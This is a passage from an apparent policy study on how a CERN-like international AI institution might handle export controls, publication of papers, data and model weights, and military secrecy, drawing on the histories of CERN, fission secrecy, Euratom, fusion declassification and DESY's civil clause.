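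CERN probably kept within the publication rule throughout, because anyone could read the papers online. The delay mattered more to the authors, particularly young physicists who needed journal articles with their names on them to get their next job. If Article II had required publication in a journal, a dispute about affiliations could have put CERN in breach of its treaty.

### Who could use an AI institution's chips

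Computers are an AI laboratory's main instrument, whereas the Cray was secondary to CERN's accelerators. A condition that barred people of some nationalities from using an AI laboratory's computers would therefore keep them from doing the research at all.

The United States controls the export of many of the chips such a laboratory would need. Since October 2022 it has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. A year later it extended the requirement to more countries, including the Gulf states, and to companies headquartered in China that buy chips elsewhere. These rules depend mainly on where the chips go and where the buyer is headquartered. They do not generally forbid a Chinese citizen to use chips already in a European computer centre.

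The need for a licence can still depend on what the computing power is used for. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies renting out computing power that they might need a licence to let firms based in China train AI models on advanced chips, if they knew the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An institution that enforces a ban on military work should rarely be in that position, provided it knows what its users are doing.

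An older American rule depends directly on nationality. If someone shows a foreign citizen controlled technology, such as unpublished details of how to make a chip, the law can treat this as an export to that citizen's country. The rule doesn't cover published research or, normally, ordinary use of a computer. It would therefore affect engineers who design or build the institution's hardware more than researchers who train models on it.

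These rules can change quickly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a much broader rule that let eighteen close allies buy advanced chips fairly freely and limited sales to most other countries. The eighteen included France but not Switzerland, although CERN's site straddles their border. In May 2025, before most of the rule had taken effect, the department announced that it would rescind it. During those four months, an institution modelled on CERN could not have known whether its two host countries would be able to buy the same chips.

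The greater danger to an international institution may be a condition in a single licence. The existence of the Cray arrangement was officially secret, and no public rule about CERN mentioned it. A government that has to approve a shipment of AI chips could likewise demand a list of permitted nationalities. In 2025 this was more likely for a computer centre in the Gulf, which needed a licence, than for one in France or Switzerland, which generally did not need one.

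The supervised access that American officials considered in 1985 would be a reasonable compromise for an AI institution. The institution could admit researchers of every nationality, require them to say what they were training, and record what they ran. Even the officials who wanted a ban seem to have agreed that foreign scientists were unlikely to do direct military work on a machine if they thought someone was watching. Their difficulty was with remote users. The NSF considered it impracticable to secure every distant terminal and proposed protecting the computers through which users connected. Nearly all AI researchers work remotely, so the institution would need such central controls from the start.

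In *High-Performance Computing* (1994), Goodman, Levin and other American and Russian specialists offer another argument for supervision. They pointed out that if one side has complete control, the other has no chance to show that it can be trusted. They preferred small steps that let each side prove its good faith. One of the Russians worked at Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory, so the group had an interest in the outcome, but the argument does not depend on who made it.

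Goodman and colleagues also explained why controls on computers tend to weaken. By the early 1990s, factories were mass-producing ordinary processors so small that tens or hundreds would fit in a suitcase. Builders could combine them into powerful machines, and regulations risked being out of date before publication. An institution that can wait a few years for its hardware may therefore escape most export conditions, but a frontier AI laboratory needs the newest chips, which governments most want to control.

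The publication rule would make the bargaining harder. The United States could let CERN publish what it calculated on the Cray because a physics result did not give its readers access to a supercomputer. If an AI institution released a model's weights, a researcher whom the licence barred from the institution's computers could still download the model and run it elsewhere. A government that restricted access to the chips would then have a strong reason to demand limits on releasing the weights too.

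## What CERN publishes and what it withholds

An AI institution would have to decide whether model weights count as results before it could promise a government anything about them. The publication rule in CERN's 1953 Convention covers "the results of its experimental and theoretical work", but the Convention does not define a result. CERN's practice is a useful guide, because since 2014 the laboratory has written down most of what it releases, when, and under what licence. *Open Science at CERN and CERN Open Science Office* (Gentil-Beccot and Dahlkemper, 2025) quotes that rule to CERN's researchers before introducing any of these policies.

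### Papers

CERN adopted its open-access policy for papers in 2014 and last revised it in 2021. CERN authors must make every original research article free to read as soon as it is published and put a copy in CERN's repository. Gentil-Beccot and Dahlkemper explain that the policy applies to the experimental collaborations as well as to staff, fellows and associates who are allowed to sign as CERN authors. The default licence, CC BY, lets anyone copy, adapt or sell the work if they credit the authors.

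CERN shares the cost of publishing through SCOAP3, the Sponsoring Consortium for Open Access Publishing in Particle Physics. SCOAP3 began in 2014 and now has more than 3,000 partners, mostly libraries and research institutions, in 47 countries. They pay into a common fund at CERN, which pays eleven leading journals for each article up to a yearly maximum. Authors and readers pay nothing. Gentil-Beccot (2026), in *SCOAP3*, counts 75,004 articles in the first ten years, over 90% of the field's output. SCOAP3's accounts list fewer, about 70,000 by the end of 2024, at a total cost of €83 million, or roughly €1,200 an article.

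SCOAP3 covers only about half of CERN's papers. According to CERN's *Open-access mechanisms*, the laboratory pays for most of the others through agreements with twelve publishers, and it also pays individual fees of up to 4,000 Swiss francs. A few articles are not paid for, typically because the corresponding author works elsewhere and the CERN author did not ask for the money in time. Readers can get the manuscripts of these articles for free, but not the journals' final versions.

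In a working draft of its first open-science report, CERN said that more than 96% of its articles were open access in both 2023 and 2024. COKI, a project that tracks open access worldwide, puts the share at 75%, but its figure covers 2000 to 2023, including fourteen years before the policy existed.

Since 2025 SCOAP3 has also used its payments to encourage other kinds of openness. CERN scores each publisher out of 31 points, and the score can raise or cut the payment by up to 10%. The average score in the first year was 15.41. Publishers earned almost full marks for linking articles to data and software, based on information they supplied themselves. When CERN looked for the links itself the next year, it found too little progress to award points. An AI institution that let its members report on their own openness could expect the same problem.

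### Data from the collider

For most of CERN's history, experimenters published their conclusions but kept the data. CMS, one of the four large experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), first approved a policy on opening its data in March 2012, according to the CMS collaboration's *2020 CMS data preservation, re-use and open access policy* (2020). CERN launched a public data portal in 2014. At the end of 2020, all four experiments endorsed a common policy, partly because one experiment's decision put pressure on the others.

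In that policy, CERN (2020) distinguishes four levels of data:

- **Level 1** is the published result. The experiments release the paper together with supporting numbers and statistical information.
- **Level 2** consists of small, simplified samples for teaching. Each experiment sets its own schedule, and the samples are not good enough for research.
- **Level 3** is reconstructed data, in which software has turned the detector's signals into particles with measured properties. Physicists do most of their research with this. An experiment aims to start releasing it within five years of the end of a run, a period of data-taking that lasts several years. It may hold back data that its members are still analysing, and it need not release everything until the collaboration closes.
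- **Level 4** is the raw data from the detector. There is no date for a general release, though an experiment may publish samples.

The experiments release Level 3 data under CC0, which waives their rights to it. Users must still cite the data and take responsibility for their own claims.

In practice, outsiders wait years for data. ATLAS released its proton data from 2015 and 2016 in July 2024. LHCb finished releasing data from the collider's first run, which ended in 2013, in December 2023. CMS had released its full set of proton data from that run a year earlier. ALICE had yet to make its first large release when CERN drafted its report in 2025. The smaller LHC experiments had endorsed the policy but had no detailed plans for carrying it out, and CERN was still discussing a policy for its antiproton experiments. CERN's computing department had promised storage only until the end of 2025.

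### Why some data stay closed

CERN keeps raw data closed for practical reasons. The files are enormous, and nobody can use them properly without detailed knowledge of the detector and a lot of computing power. Even members of the collaboration have no general access to them, because central teams first turn them into Level 3 data. According to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), the LHC experiments recorded 252 petabytes of raw data that year, about fifty times the 5 petabytes that Naim (2025) reports for the whole public portal in June 2024. Some data no longer exist, because ALICE reduced its 2025 proton data to 4.5% of their original volume before long-term storage.

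The delay in releasing Level 3 data gives the collaboration time to understand the data and make the first discoveries. The people who build and run a detector are largely paid by their home institutes, and access to the data is much of their reward. The experiments' managers worried that they could lose this labour if people could analyse the data without contributing (CERN, 2023). They also worried that careless outsiders would make false claims, and that preparing the data would take staff and storage they did not have.

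CERN also withholds unfinished analyses. Its open-access policy applies to peer-reviewed articles, and authors need approval before they post a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed. Even after publication, some of the material behind a result may remain unreleased. CMS lets its members release the full statistical model behind an analysis, which helps outsiders test other theories against it, but they had done so for only three analyses by the time of the draft report. For comparison, CMS submitted 84 papers in 2025 alone.

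CERN also protects some information about people and computer systems. It asks researchers to plan how to protect sensitive data, and it accepts "specific security concerns" as a possible reason for keeping software closed. These exceptions are narrow and presumably concern privacy and cyberattacks more than discoveries in physics.

The data policy does not mention danger. An AI laboratory that copied it would have a way to decide what it had the resources to release and how long a head start its researchers deserved, but nobody would have to ask whether a release could help someone cause serious harm.

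Judging by CERN's record, civilian status removes one strong reason for secrecy, but someone still has to pay for storage, prepare the files and give up a competitive advantage. This is a weaker claim than that of Altmann and colleagues, who argue that only purely civilian projects can guarantee results open to the whole world.

### Software and hardware

CERN's open-science policy of 1 October 2022 covers papers, data, software and hardware together. In it, CERN (2022) promises to release software as open source "wherever possible" and describes research software as "an integral part of its research products". Physicists must also be able to analyse the experiments' data with open-source programs.

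CERN uses licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, which accepts only licences that allow use for any purpose. CERN therefore cannot forbid armies to use software released under them. Its open-source office, set up in 2023, helps teams choose a licence. CERN reports that software is now open by default and that teams no longer need their department's approval. Long before it had this policy, CERN put the software of the World Wide Web into the public domain in 1993.

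Hardware is much less open. CERN published its Open Hardware Licence in 2011, and by the end of 2024 engineers had used the current version for 1,343 projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code and designs. But only 15 of the roughly 200 circuit-board designs that CERN's electronics drawing office handled in 2024 were open, and CERN had made little progress in opening up its mechanical designs. Its technology-transfer group advises on whether to share a design openly or license it commercially.

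Posting a design takes little effort, but preparing it for release takes staff time. CERN estimated that opening its library of electronic components alone would take several months of work, partly because other people own some of the 3D models in it.

### The AI equivalents

When it announced the data policy, CERN suggested that other scientific organisations could use it as a blueprint. The table shows how CERN's practice would apply to the main outputs of an AI laboratory.

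| AI output | Nearest CERN equivalent | CERN's practice | The same practice in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Level 1: articles | Free to read at once | Publish at once |
| Evaluation results: test scores and the model's answers | Level 1: supporting data | Supporting data with the paper; full statistical models optional | Publish scores with the paper; full answers optional |
| Small models and data samples for teaching | Level 2 | Each experiment decides when | Release when ready |
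| Code for training and testing | Research software | Open by default | Release unless there is a stated reason not to |
| Training data | Level 3 | First releases within about five years of a run; full release when the collaboration closes | Release after a delay, where the law allows |
| Weights | Level 3, or the accelerator | Releases the data after a delay; keeps the machine | Release after a delay, or keep |
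| Training logs | Level 4 | Samples only | Samples only |

An AI laboratory's papers and code are closely comparable to CERN's, but its training data are only partly comparable to CERN's experimental data. The LHC experiments measured their own data and can waive the rights to them. An AI laboratory trains its models largely on text and images that other people made, so it may have no right to republish them, and some of the material may also be private.

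Training logs, like raw data, record what happened during an experiment. A log might show the model's error at each step and every hardware failure. CERN's reasons for keeping raw data closed would not apply to these logs, because they are far smaller than the LHC's raw data and specialists elsewhere can read them. Laboratories also save copies of the weights at intervals during training. If the "logs" included those copies, publishing them would release a nearly finished model.

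### Are weights a result?

A laboratory that publishes its papers but keeps its weights can make a good case that it has followed the clause. The Convention lists accelerators and "ancillary apparatus" as things CERN builds and operates, while the duty to publish covers only results. On this reading, a trained model is a machine, like a collider. Researchers must publish what they learn from experiments on it, but they don't have to publish the model itself.

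CERN's history supports this narrow reading, and lawyers give a lot of weight to how the parties to a treaty have applied it. The laboratory ran for sixty years before it had a public data portal, and it still keeps most of its circuit-board designs closed. If "results" meant everything useful the laboratory produced, CERN would have been in breach of its treaty from the start. In its data policy, CERN calls peer-reviewed papers the experiments' "primary scientific output". It also describes its openness policies as reflecting values in the Convention, which is a weaker claim than saying the Convention requires each release.

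The case against starts from how a model is made. CERN's engineers design an accelerator and know what each part is for, whereas a model's weights come out of an expensive experiment, the training run, and contain nearly everything it produced. A paper that reports a model's test scores describes that result but doesn't include it. Readers can't check the scores without access to the model, and few could afford to train another.

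Ouvrir la science's *Publication of the 2024 French Open Science Monitor* describes software as "a tool, a result and an object of study", and the same is true of model weights. CERN's own policy counts research software among its products. The drafters of Article II seem to have expected some results that would not fit in a journal, since they wrote "published or otherwise made generally available".

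CERN's reasons for withholding data are also weak when applied to model weights. Skilled outsiders can copy and use weights without having helped train the model. The researchers' claim to use them first would justify a delay, but not permanent secrecy. A laboratory that withheld its weights permanently would need another reason, such as danger or commercial value, and Article II has no exception for either.

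Whether a model's weights count as a result that must be published probably depends on what the institution is for. If a safety centre trains a model to study how models fail, its findings are the result and the model is mainly apparatus. Papers would satisfy the clause, although other researchers would find the work harder to repeat. If states pool their money to build a frontier model, the model is what they paid for, and it would be strange not to count its weights as a result. A court might still accept the narrow reading that excludes weights, because CERN's practice supports it, but the publication rule would then not cover the institution's most important product.

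CERN's five-year delay might be a compromise, but a fixed delay protects the researchers' head start much better than it protects the public. A frontier model would be far behind the leading systems by the time the institution released it, so its members would lose little of their advantage. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon when it was new could still do so five years later, unless defences had improved in the meantime.

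The institution could also let everyone use the model on its servers and argue that this makes the model "generally available" while the weights stay private. Users could test many of the claims in its papers, but they could not inspect the weights or retrain the model freely, and the institution could cut off their access at any time. By contrast, someone who downloads CERN's open data can keep using it whatever CERN later decides.

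An AI institution's founding treaty should mention weights by name rather than leave this choice to the word "results". It would need to specify whether the institution must release them, may delay their release, or may keep them, and who decides. At the LHC, each experiment has wide discretion over when to release its data, which works because a late release mostly inconveniences other physicists. The researchers who trained an AI model would have a personal interest in publishing or keeping it, and a bad decision could harm people far outside the laboratory.

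## Euratom and fission secrecy: what governments did with the militarily valuable part of nuclear physics

CERN could leave decisions about publication largely to its physicists because armies had little use for their results. Fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, belongs to a neighbouring field with enormous military value. Some physicists tried to stop publication on fission within months of its discovery, and after the war the United States required secrecy by law. When six European states set up Euratom, a joint civilian organisation for atomic energy, in 1957, they included secrecy rules in its treaty.

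### Physicists try to stop publication

In 1935 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution, proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He was worried about nuclear chain reactions, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split further nuclei, though nobody yet knew how to start one. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his campaign from private papers and interviews. British physicists found secrecy alien to science and thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

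News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he thought unlikely, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen.

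On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris included Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, later one of CERN's planners. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. Weart described a more tentative letter, in which Szilard suggested that physicists might need to prevent publication and promised to cable if they agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

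The Columbia group had found the same thing. It sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi then reluctantly agreed to ask the journal to delay them. At the end of the month Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled a fuller plan to Halban. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to prove who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Co-operating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts. This was an early form of tiered access, in which some groups can see more of a result than others. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers.

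Joliot refused in early April, partly because he believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might not get the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They expected copies of the private papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced their discovery, so it no longer seemed to be secret.

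Most of these reasons are about trust in rivals rather than the value of openness. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Niels Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. In Weart's account, the paper set off official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

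### How the journals came to hold papers back

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States kept publishing. An American government committee left censorship to the physicists. Szilard withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor in February 1940 and persuaded others to hold back papers one at a time. He also suggested paying extra to young physicists who gave up a publication, since they had not yet made their names.

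Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could help sustain a reactor. He kept the result secret only after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked him to. Louis Turner at Princeton agreed to delay publishing his prediction that reactors could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium.

Then in June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards plutonium, because they had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. At about the same time Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who headed a subcommittee of the National Research Council, began writing to journal editors to ask them to send him fission papers before printing them. His committee let the harmless papers through and circulated the others to a small number of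 researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers later with their original dates, so their authors would eventually get the credit. Within a few weeks the arrangement covered all American fission research, though no law required it. German troops were overrunning France, and physicists who had opposed secrecy six months earlier now accepted it.

By then anyone could read that fission releases two or three neutrons and that the rare isotope uranium-235 splits most readily. But the withheld results on carbon and plutonium were more useful to someone building a bomb. German physicists later measured carbon wrongly, abandoned it and relied on deuterium, of which they never had enough. Weart suggests that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is uncertain because the German project had other weaknesses, but the case suggests that secrecy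 can still be worthwhile when it starts late.

Breit's committee could hide particular results, but it could not hide the absence of papers from a whole field. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched Western journals for responses to a discovery about fission that he had helped make in 1940. He found none, and noticed that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin that April. Soviet spies had already reported on the British project, so his letter was not Moscow's only warning.

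### Secrecy becomes law

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced this voluntary system with a legal one. *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes its "born secret" provision, under which information about atomic energy was classified from the moment someone created it. The provision covered the design and use of weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use to generate power. The new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could release information that it judged safe, whereas CERN's rule makes publication the default.

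Because the law covered nuclear power as well as weapons, it made much civilian research secret too. But it could not stop people from working out the secrets for themselves. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who tried to work out the technical details of the bomb in the autumn of 1945. They had no connection with the Manhattan Project, so they had no duty to keep its secrets. In 1948, American, British and Canadian officials acknowledged that any competent rival could eventually discover a scientific fact for itself, and that continued secrecy after that only held back the scientists who practised it.

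### Why CERN's founders chose accelerators

Reactor research was still largely secret when Isidor Rabi, an American Nobel laureate, proposed regional research centres for Europe at a UNESCO meeting in Florence in June 1950. Rabi often named Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York as his model. Brookhaven was building both a large accelerator and a reactor, so many Europeans assumed he was suggesting both.

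John Krige shows in Physics Today that Rabi firmly opposed a reactor. Rabi thought a reactor would undermine any joint laboratory, because governments would put their national interests and their private atomic dealings with Washington first. The equipment had to help European physics without directly strengthening any member's industry or armed forces. Rabi wanted Europeans to copy Brookhaven's organisation, in which nine universities, some of them rivals, shared expensive machines.

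West Germany's involvement made a reactor still harder to propose. An Allied law of 1946 banned applied nuclear physics and reactor construction there, and in 1948 the American military government refused to let scientists in Göttingen have even a small accelerator built. Inviting West Germany into a joint accelerator laboratory was already a radical change of policy, and Krige notes that it stopped short of giving German scientists access to a reactor.

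Military and industrial secrecy therefore largely explains why the founders left out a reactor. Krige's account, Kowarski's recollections and Strasser's history agree on this. Secrecy does not fully explain why they chose an accelerator, which also offered important new physics. The military and industrial motives are hard to separate because the same reactor could serve both purposes.

Timing also mattered. According to TIME's *Monster Conference*, a United Nations conference in Geneva lifted the secrecy on reactor technology in 1955, the year after CERN's Convention took effect. If CERN's founders had met a few years later, they would have had less reason to worry about secrecy, but governments would still have wanted to protect their own nuclear industries.

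### Euratom: a civilian organisation with secrecy built in

In March 1957, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, to help their nuclear industries grow. Euratom dealt with fission, the branch of nuclear physics that CERN had avoided. The treaty, now in force as the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), has no equivalent of CERN's ban on military work.

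Euratom has no general duty to publish its results. Its executive, the Commission, must publish Euratom's research programmes and regular progress reports. The Commission passes other information to member states, people and companies, and may require them to keep it confidential. Companies can also pay to license Euratom's patents. Unlike CERN, which publishes for the public at large, Euratom shares information mainly with its members and their industries.

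Article 24 adds a system for military secrets. It applies to information from Euratom's own research whose disclosure could harm the defence interests of even one member, and it works as follows:

1. If the Commission thinks information is sensitive, it assigns a provisional secrecy grade and sends the information to the member states, which must protect it in the same way.
2. The member states have three months to say whether they want to keep the grade, change it or remove it.
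3. The highest grade that any of them requests then applies.
4. The Council, which represents the governments, can change or remove the grade only by a unanimous vote.

A single government can therefore make a result secret and then veto its release. CERN's members must also agree unanimously to change its ban on military work or its duty to publish, but there a single government can use its veto to keep research open.

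Under Article 25, a government that reports a sensitive patent application chooses its security grade, and the other members must respect that grade. The government can refuse to let them see or use the invention only for defence reasons. The government that asks for secrecy is also responsible for any damage the secrecy causes the applicant, which gives it some reason not to ask too often.

The Euratom Council's *Regulation (Euratom) No 3* (1958) set out procedures for applying these articles. It created four grades of secrecy, from "Eura-Restricted" to "Eura-Top Secret". Staff had to keep top-secret papers in cabinets with triple combination locks and send them abroad by diplomatic bag, accompanied by two people. For all but the lowest grade, readers needed a security clearance as well as a reason to see the information. Each person's government did the screening, and Euratom's Security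 Bureau had to accept a refusal of clearance, so a government could keep its own citizens out of classified work at an institution it shared with five other governments.

The treaty also exempts military material from inspection. Euratom's inspectors check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium from its declared use, and they have access at all times to the relevant places, data and people. If someone refuses them entry, the Commission can ask the European Court of Justice for an order, and the court's president must decide within three days. Article 84 forbids any discrimination between uses, but inspections may not cover material that is being specially processed for defence, or that has since been stored in a military establishment. Euratom legally owns only the plutonium and enriched uranium subject to inspection, so it does not own the exempt military material.

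CERN excludes work that has a military purpose, whereas Euratom checks whether owners of nuclear material use it as they declared. France could therefore belong to Euratom while developing nuclear weapons, and it tested its first bomb in February 1960.

Euratom still inspects civilian nuclear material across the European Union. Joint research on fission was less successful. Plans for a shared uranium enrichment plant failed, and France built its own for its weapons programme. Member states backed competing reactor designs, and by 1968 they could no longer agree on a five-year research programme, so they kept Euratom's research centre running one year at a time. The treaty had a procedure for handling secrecy, so secrecy was probably not the main cause. But the procedure could not make governments share technology from which they expected military or commercial gains of their own.

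### Fusion research moves into the open

Euratom did better with fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei. Fusion provides much of the energy of a hydrogen bomb, and from the early 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union secretly studied how to control it to generate electricity. By September 1958 all three had made much of this research public.

In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, who led Soviet work on controlled fusion, accompanied the Soviet leaders to Britain and lectured openly on the subject at Harwell, the British atomic research centre (Curli, 2022, *The Origins of Euratom's Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion*). The American government still kept the whole subject "rigidly secret", according to TIME's *Soviet-Controlled Fusion*.

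American officials disagreed about how to respond. Later that year, according to AEC minutes, the commissioners voted three to one to work with Britain on a joint guide to what they could release, with the chairman, Lewis Strauss, voting against. The AEC had earlier declassified the principle behind one method of enriching uranium. Willard Libby, another commissioner, believed that this had improved the American process, while Strauss thought the Soviet Union had probably used the same information to develop its own process. Both men may have been right, because publishing a useful method can help both its owner and a rival.

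The two governments released their research in stages, including a large batch in January 1958, and announced full declassification two days before a second United Nations conference opened in Geneva. The official reason was that openness should help scientists achieve useful fusion power (The Press, *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies*, 1958). The conference showed how much effort secrecy had wasted. *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) notes that the three countries had duplicated much of each other's work with strikingly similar methods.

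The release also had political motives. Curli describes it as a deliberate step towards better relations between East and West, and national prestige was at stake after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. But similar motives did not lead governments to open the rest of nuclear research. Felice Ippolito, head of Italy's nuclear agency, noticed in Geneva that Soviet delegates were open about fusion and guarded about everything else. He thought they were open about fusion probably because its industrial uses were still so far away.

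Governments could also release some research while keeping the work closest to weapons secret. According to Hof, the 1958 release covered only magnetic confinement, which uses magnetic fields to hold very hot gas in place. Research on inertial confinement, which uses lasers or particle beams, remained classified because its physics is close to that of a hydrogen bomb. Wallerstein reports that in 1980 the State Department told the organisers of a conference on inertial confinement that it would refuse visas to eight Soviet scientists.

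### Why CERN stayed out of fusion

CERN's managers considered entering fusion research in 1958, partly to keep their engineers once the laboratory's big accelerator was finished. They proposed a joint study with Euratom. Patrick Blackett, a British adviser, objected that fusion went beyond basic research and might cause patent problems. Curli adds that Switzerland and Sweden feared the public would connect CERN with the hydrogen bomb.

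Britain had the most advanced fusion programme in Western Europe and did not want to share it. One British adviser privately admitted that others might see his delegation's conduct as "sabotage" of French and Italian interests. CERN set up a fusion study group that Euratom could only observe. In May 1959 the laboratory's leaders advised against entering a field with commercial and strategic significance. This resembles the founders' reasoning about reactors, but Hof's evidence comes from records made at the time rather than later recollections. Hof gives more weight to national competition than to legal principle. CERN also wanted to spend its money on accelerators.

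Euratom instead funded fusion research through contracts with national laboratories. Its planners expected few disputes over industrial uses because those were so far off. Curli credits the contracts with creating a European community of fusion scientists. The collaboration eventually built the Joint European Torus, a large experimental machine in England that began operating in 1983. Hof is less positive about the early years, when the members divided up the work but did not create a central laboratory like CERN. Even so, the members found it easier to share a field with distant benefits than one that could soon produce power stations and bombs.

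### Which branch frontier AI resembles

Frontier AI is closer to fission than to accelerator physics. Armed forces and companies can use a capable model as soon as it exists, so governments have strong reasons to keep the best work at home or share it only with chosen allies. Some AI research may be more like magnetic fusion. States could probably share methods for testing a model's reliability without giving away much military advantage, while keeping more sensitive work closed.

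The biggest limit of the comparison with fission is that a model's weights are easy to copy, whereas making plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant. Inspectors cannot count copies of a file the way they can weigh plutonium. They could count advanced chips, which would help them find large training projects but not a model that someone had already copied.

Euratom's exemption for defence material would also be difficult to apply to AI, because it begins when the material is specially processed for military use, and a general-purpose model may not need such processing.

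Voluntary censorship would be harder as well. Breit's committee worked because few laboratories studied fission and nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal editor's office. AI researchers are far more numerous and can post their papers online. Joliot's doubt that everyone would keep the pact would be even more reasonable today. A "born secret" law would face a different obstacle, because it would disrupt companies that already sell AI models to the public, whereas there was no civilian nuclear industry in 1946.

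An international institution that built frontier models would probably still need a procedure for keeping results secret, because its members would be unlikely to accept CERN's publication rule without one. It should avoid Euratom's voting rule, which lets one government keep a result secret indefinitely. Its treaty could instead make each secrecy grade expire after a fixed period unless a majority of members voted to renew it.

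## DESY and the European Space Agency: what an institution loses or gains by relaxing a civilian-only rule

Euratom never had a ban on military work, but two other European research bodies had rules limiting it, and both have loosened them. DESY, the German accelerator laboratory, debated its rule for two years before changing its policy in September 2026. The European Space Agency (ESA) kept the wording of its founding treaty, but its member governments gradually interpreted it more broadly.

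### Civil clauses in German research

DESY's rule was a civil clause, a commitment by a university, laboratory or funder to do or fund only civilian research. Brosius, Ossenkopf-Okada and Scheffran (2026), in *Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung*, trace the oldest German civil clause to Kiel in 1665, but the modern kind began after the Second World War. The occupying powers banned military research at the Technical University of Berlin, which had taken part in research for the V2 rocket. Altmann and colleagues recount that the new nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe adopted a clause in 1956 under Allied pressure.

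Most clauses are far more recent. Inside Higher Ed's *Challenge for German Universities' Pacifism* (2018) counted about 60, nearly 50 of them adopted from 2011 to 2015. Students' unions drove the increase, partly because German soldiers were serving abroad again and partly because of foreign military funding. In 2013 the public learned that German universities had taken more than $10 million from the US Department of Defense since 2010. One project studied desert locusts, and its sponsors hoped the work would eventually improve drones. By early 2025, 76 universities had a clause, according to Science|Business' *Germany slowly rethinks defence and security research* (2025).

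Some of the clauses specify peaceful goals, while others forbid co-operation with armed forces. The Technical University of Darmstadt told journalists that its research must have peaceful goals, but that it could still work with the German military because that is a defensive force. "Peaceful" is therefore a looser word than "civilian", and several recent disputes have been about dropping "civilian" and keeping "peaceful".

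Politicians have also attacked the clauses directly. Bavaria outlawed them in 2024, although none of its universities had one in this form. Brosius and colleagues report that the state's constitutional court upheld the ban in March 2026 but struck down a duty to co-operate with the armed forces. According to junge Welt, the court held that only the federal government is responsible for defence. Bremen's parliament refused in December 2024 to remove the clause from the state's higher education law.

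On 4 November 2026, the University of Kassel's senate removed the reference to civilian purposes from the university's clause but kept the reference to peaceful purposes. The change allows co-operation with arms companies, finanzen.at's *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026) reports. In an earlier student ballot, 82.3% voted to keep the old wording, though only 18.7% of students took part.

### The proposal at DESY

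DESY runs accelerators in Hamburg, largely to make very bright X-rays that visiting researchers use to study materials and molecules. It has a second site near Berlin. The German federal government pays 90% of DESY's costs, and two German states pay the rest.

DESY's mission statement had versions of both CERN's rules. The German text committed DESY's research to "civilian and peaceful purposes". In the English version, *Guiding principles*, the laboratory's results "are published and made available to the general public". Unlike CERN's rules, these commitments were not set by treaty, so DESY's directorate could adopt a new policy itself.

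In June 2024 the directorate asked whether the limit to civilian and peaceful research was still appropriate. Helmut Dosch, who then led DESY, told Der Spiegel that Germany had to be able to defend itself against attack to preserve its democracy. According to ExtremNews' *Direktorium möchte Desy für Militärforschung öffnen*, he planned to allow "security-relevant research" one project at a time. Such a project might use DESY's main X-ray source, PETRA III, to test whether a material would make good armour. Dosch could not rule out research on weapons systems, but he did not want DESY to become a weapons laboratory or open a military branch.

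The directorate also proposed removing the word "civilian" from the mission statement, according to Hannes Jung, a retired DESY physicist who had founded the protest group Science4Peace@DESY. The group's petition, "Not in our name", drew about 300 signatures from a staff of roughly 3,000. Other staff members agreed with the directorate. DESY set up a working group and planned a town hall meeting for May 2025. The review continued under Beate Heinemann, who took over the laboratory that April.

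In September 2026, DESY's directorate adopted a guideline permitting individual, tightly controlled projects that are not purely civilian, after a strict preliminary review and with reliable partners. DESY insists that it will keep its civilian core. Berliner Abendblatt's *Forschungszentrum Desy öffnet sich für militärische Vorhaben* reports that employees may refuse to work on such a project without giving reasons, and that DESY promises refusal will not harm their careers or pay. MOPO's *DESY öffnet sich für Militärforschung*, based on a copy of the guideline, adds that DESY may now accept contracts from the defence ministry and from armed forces.

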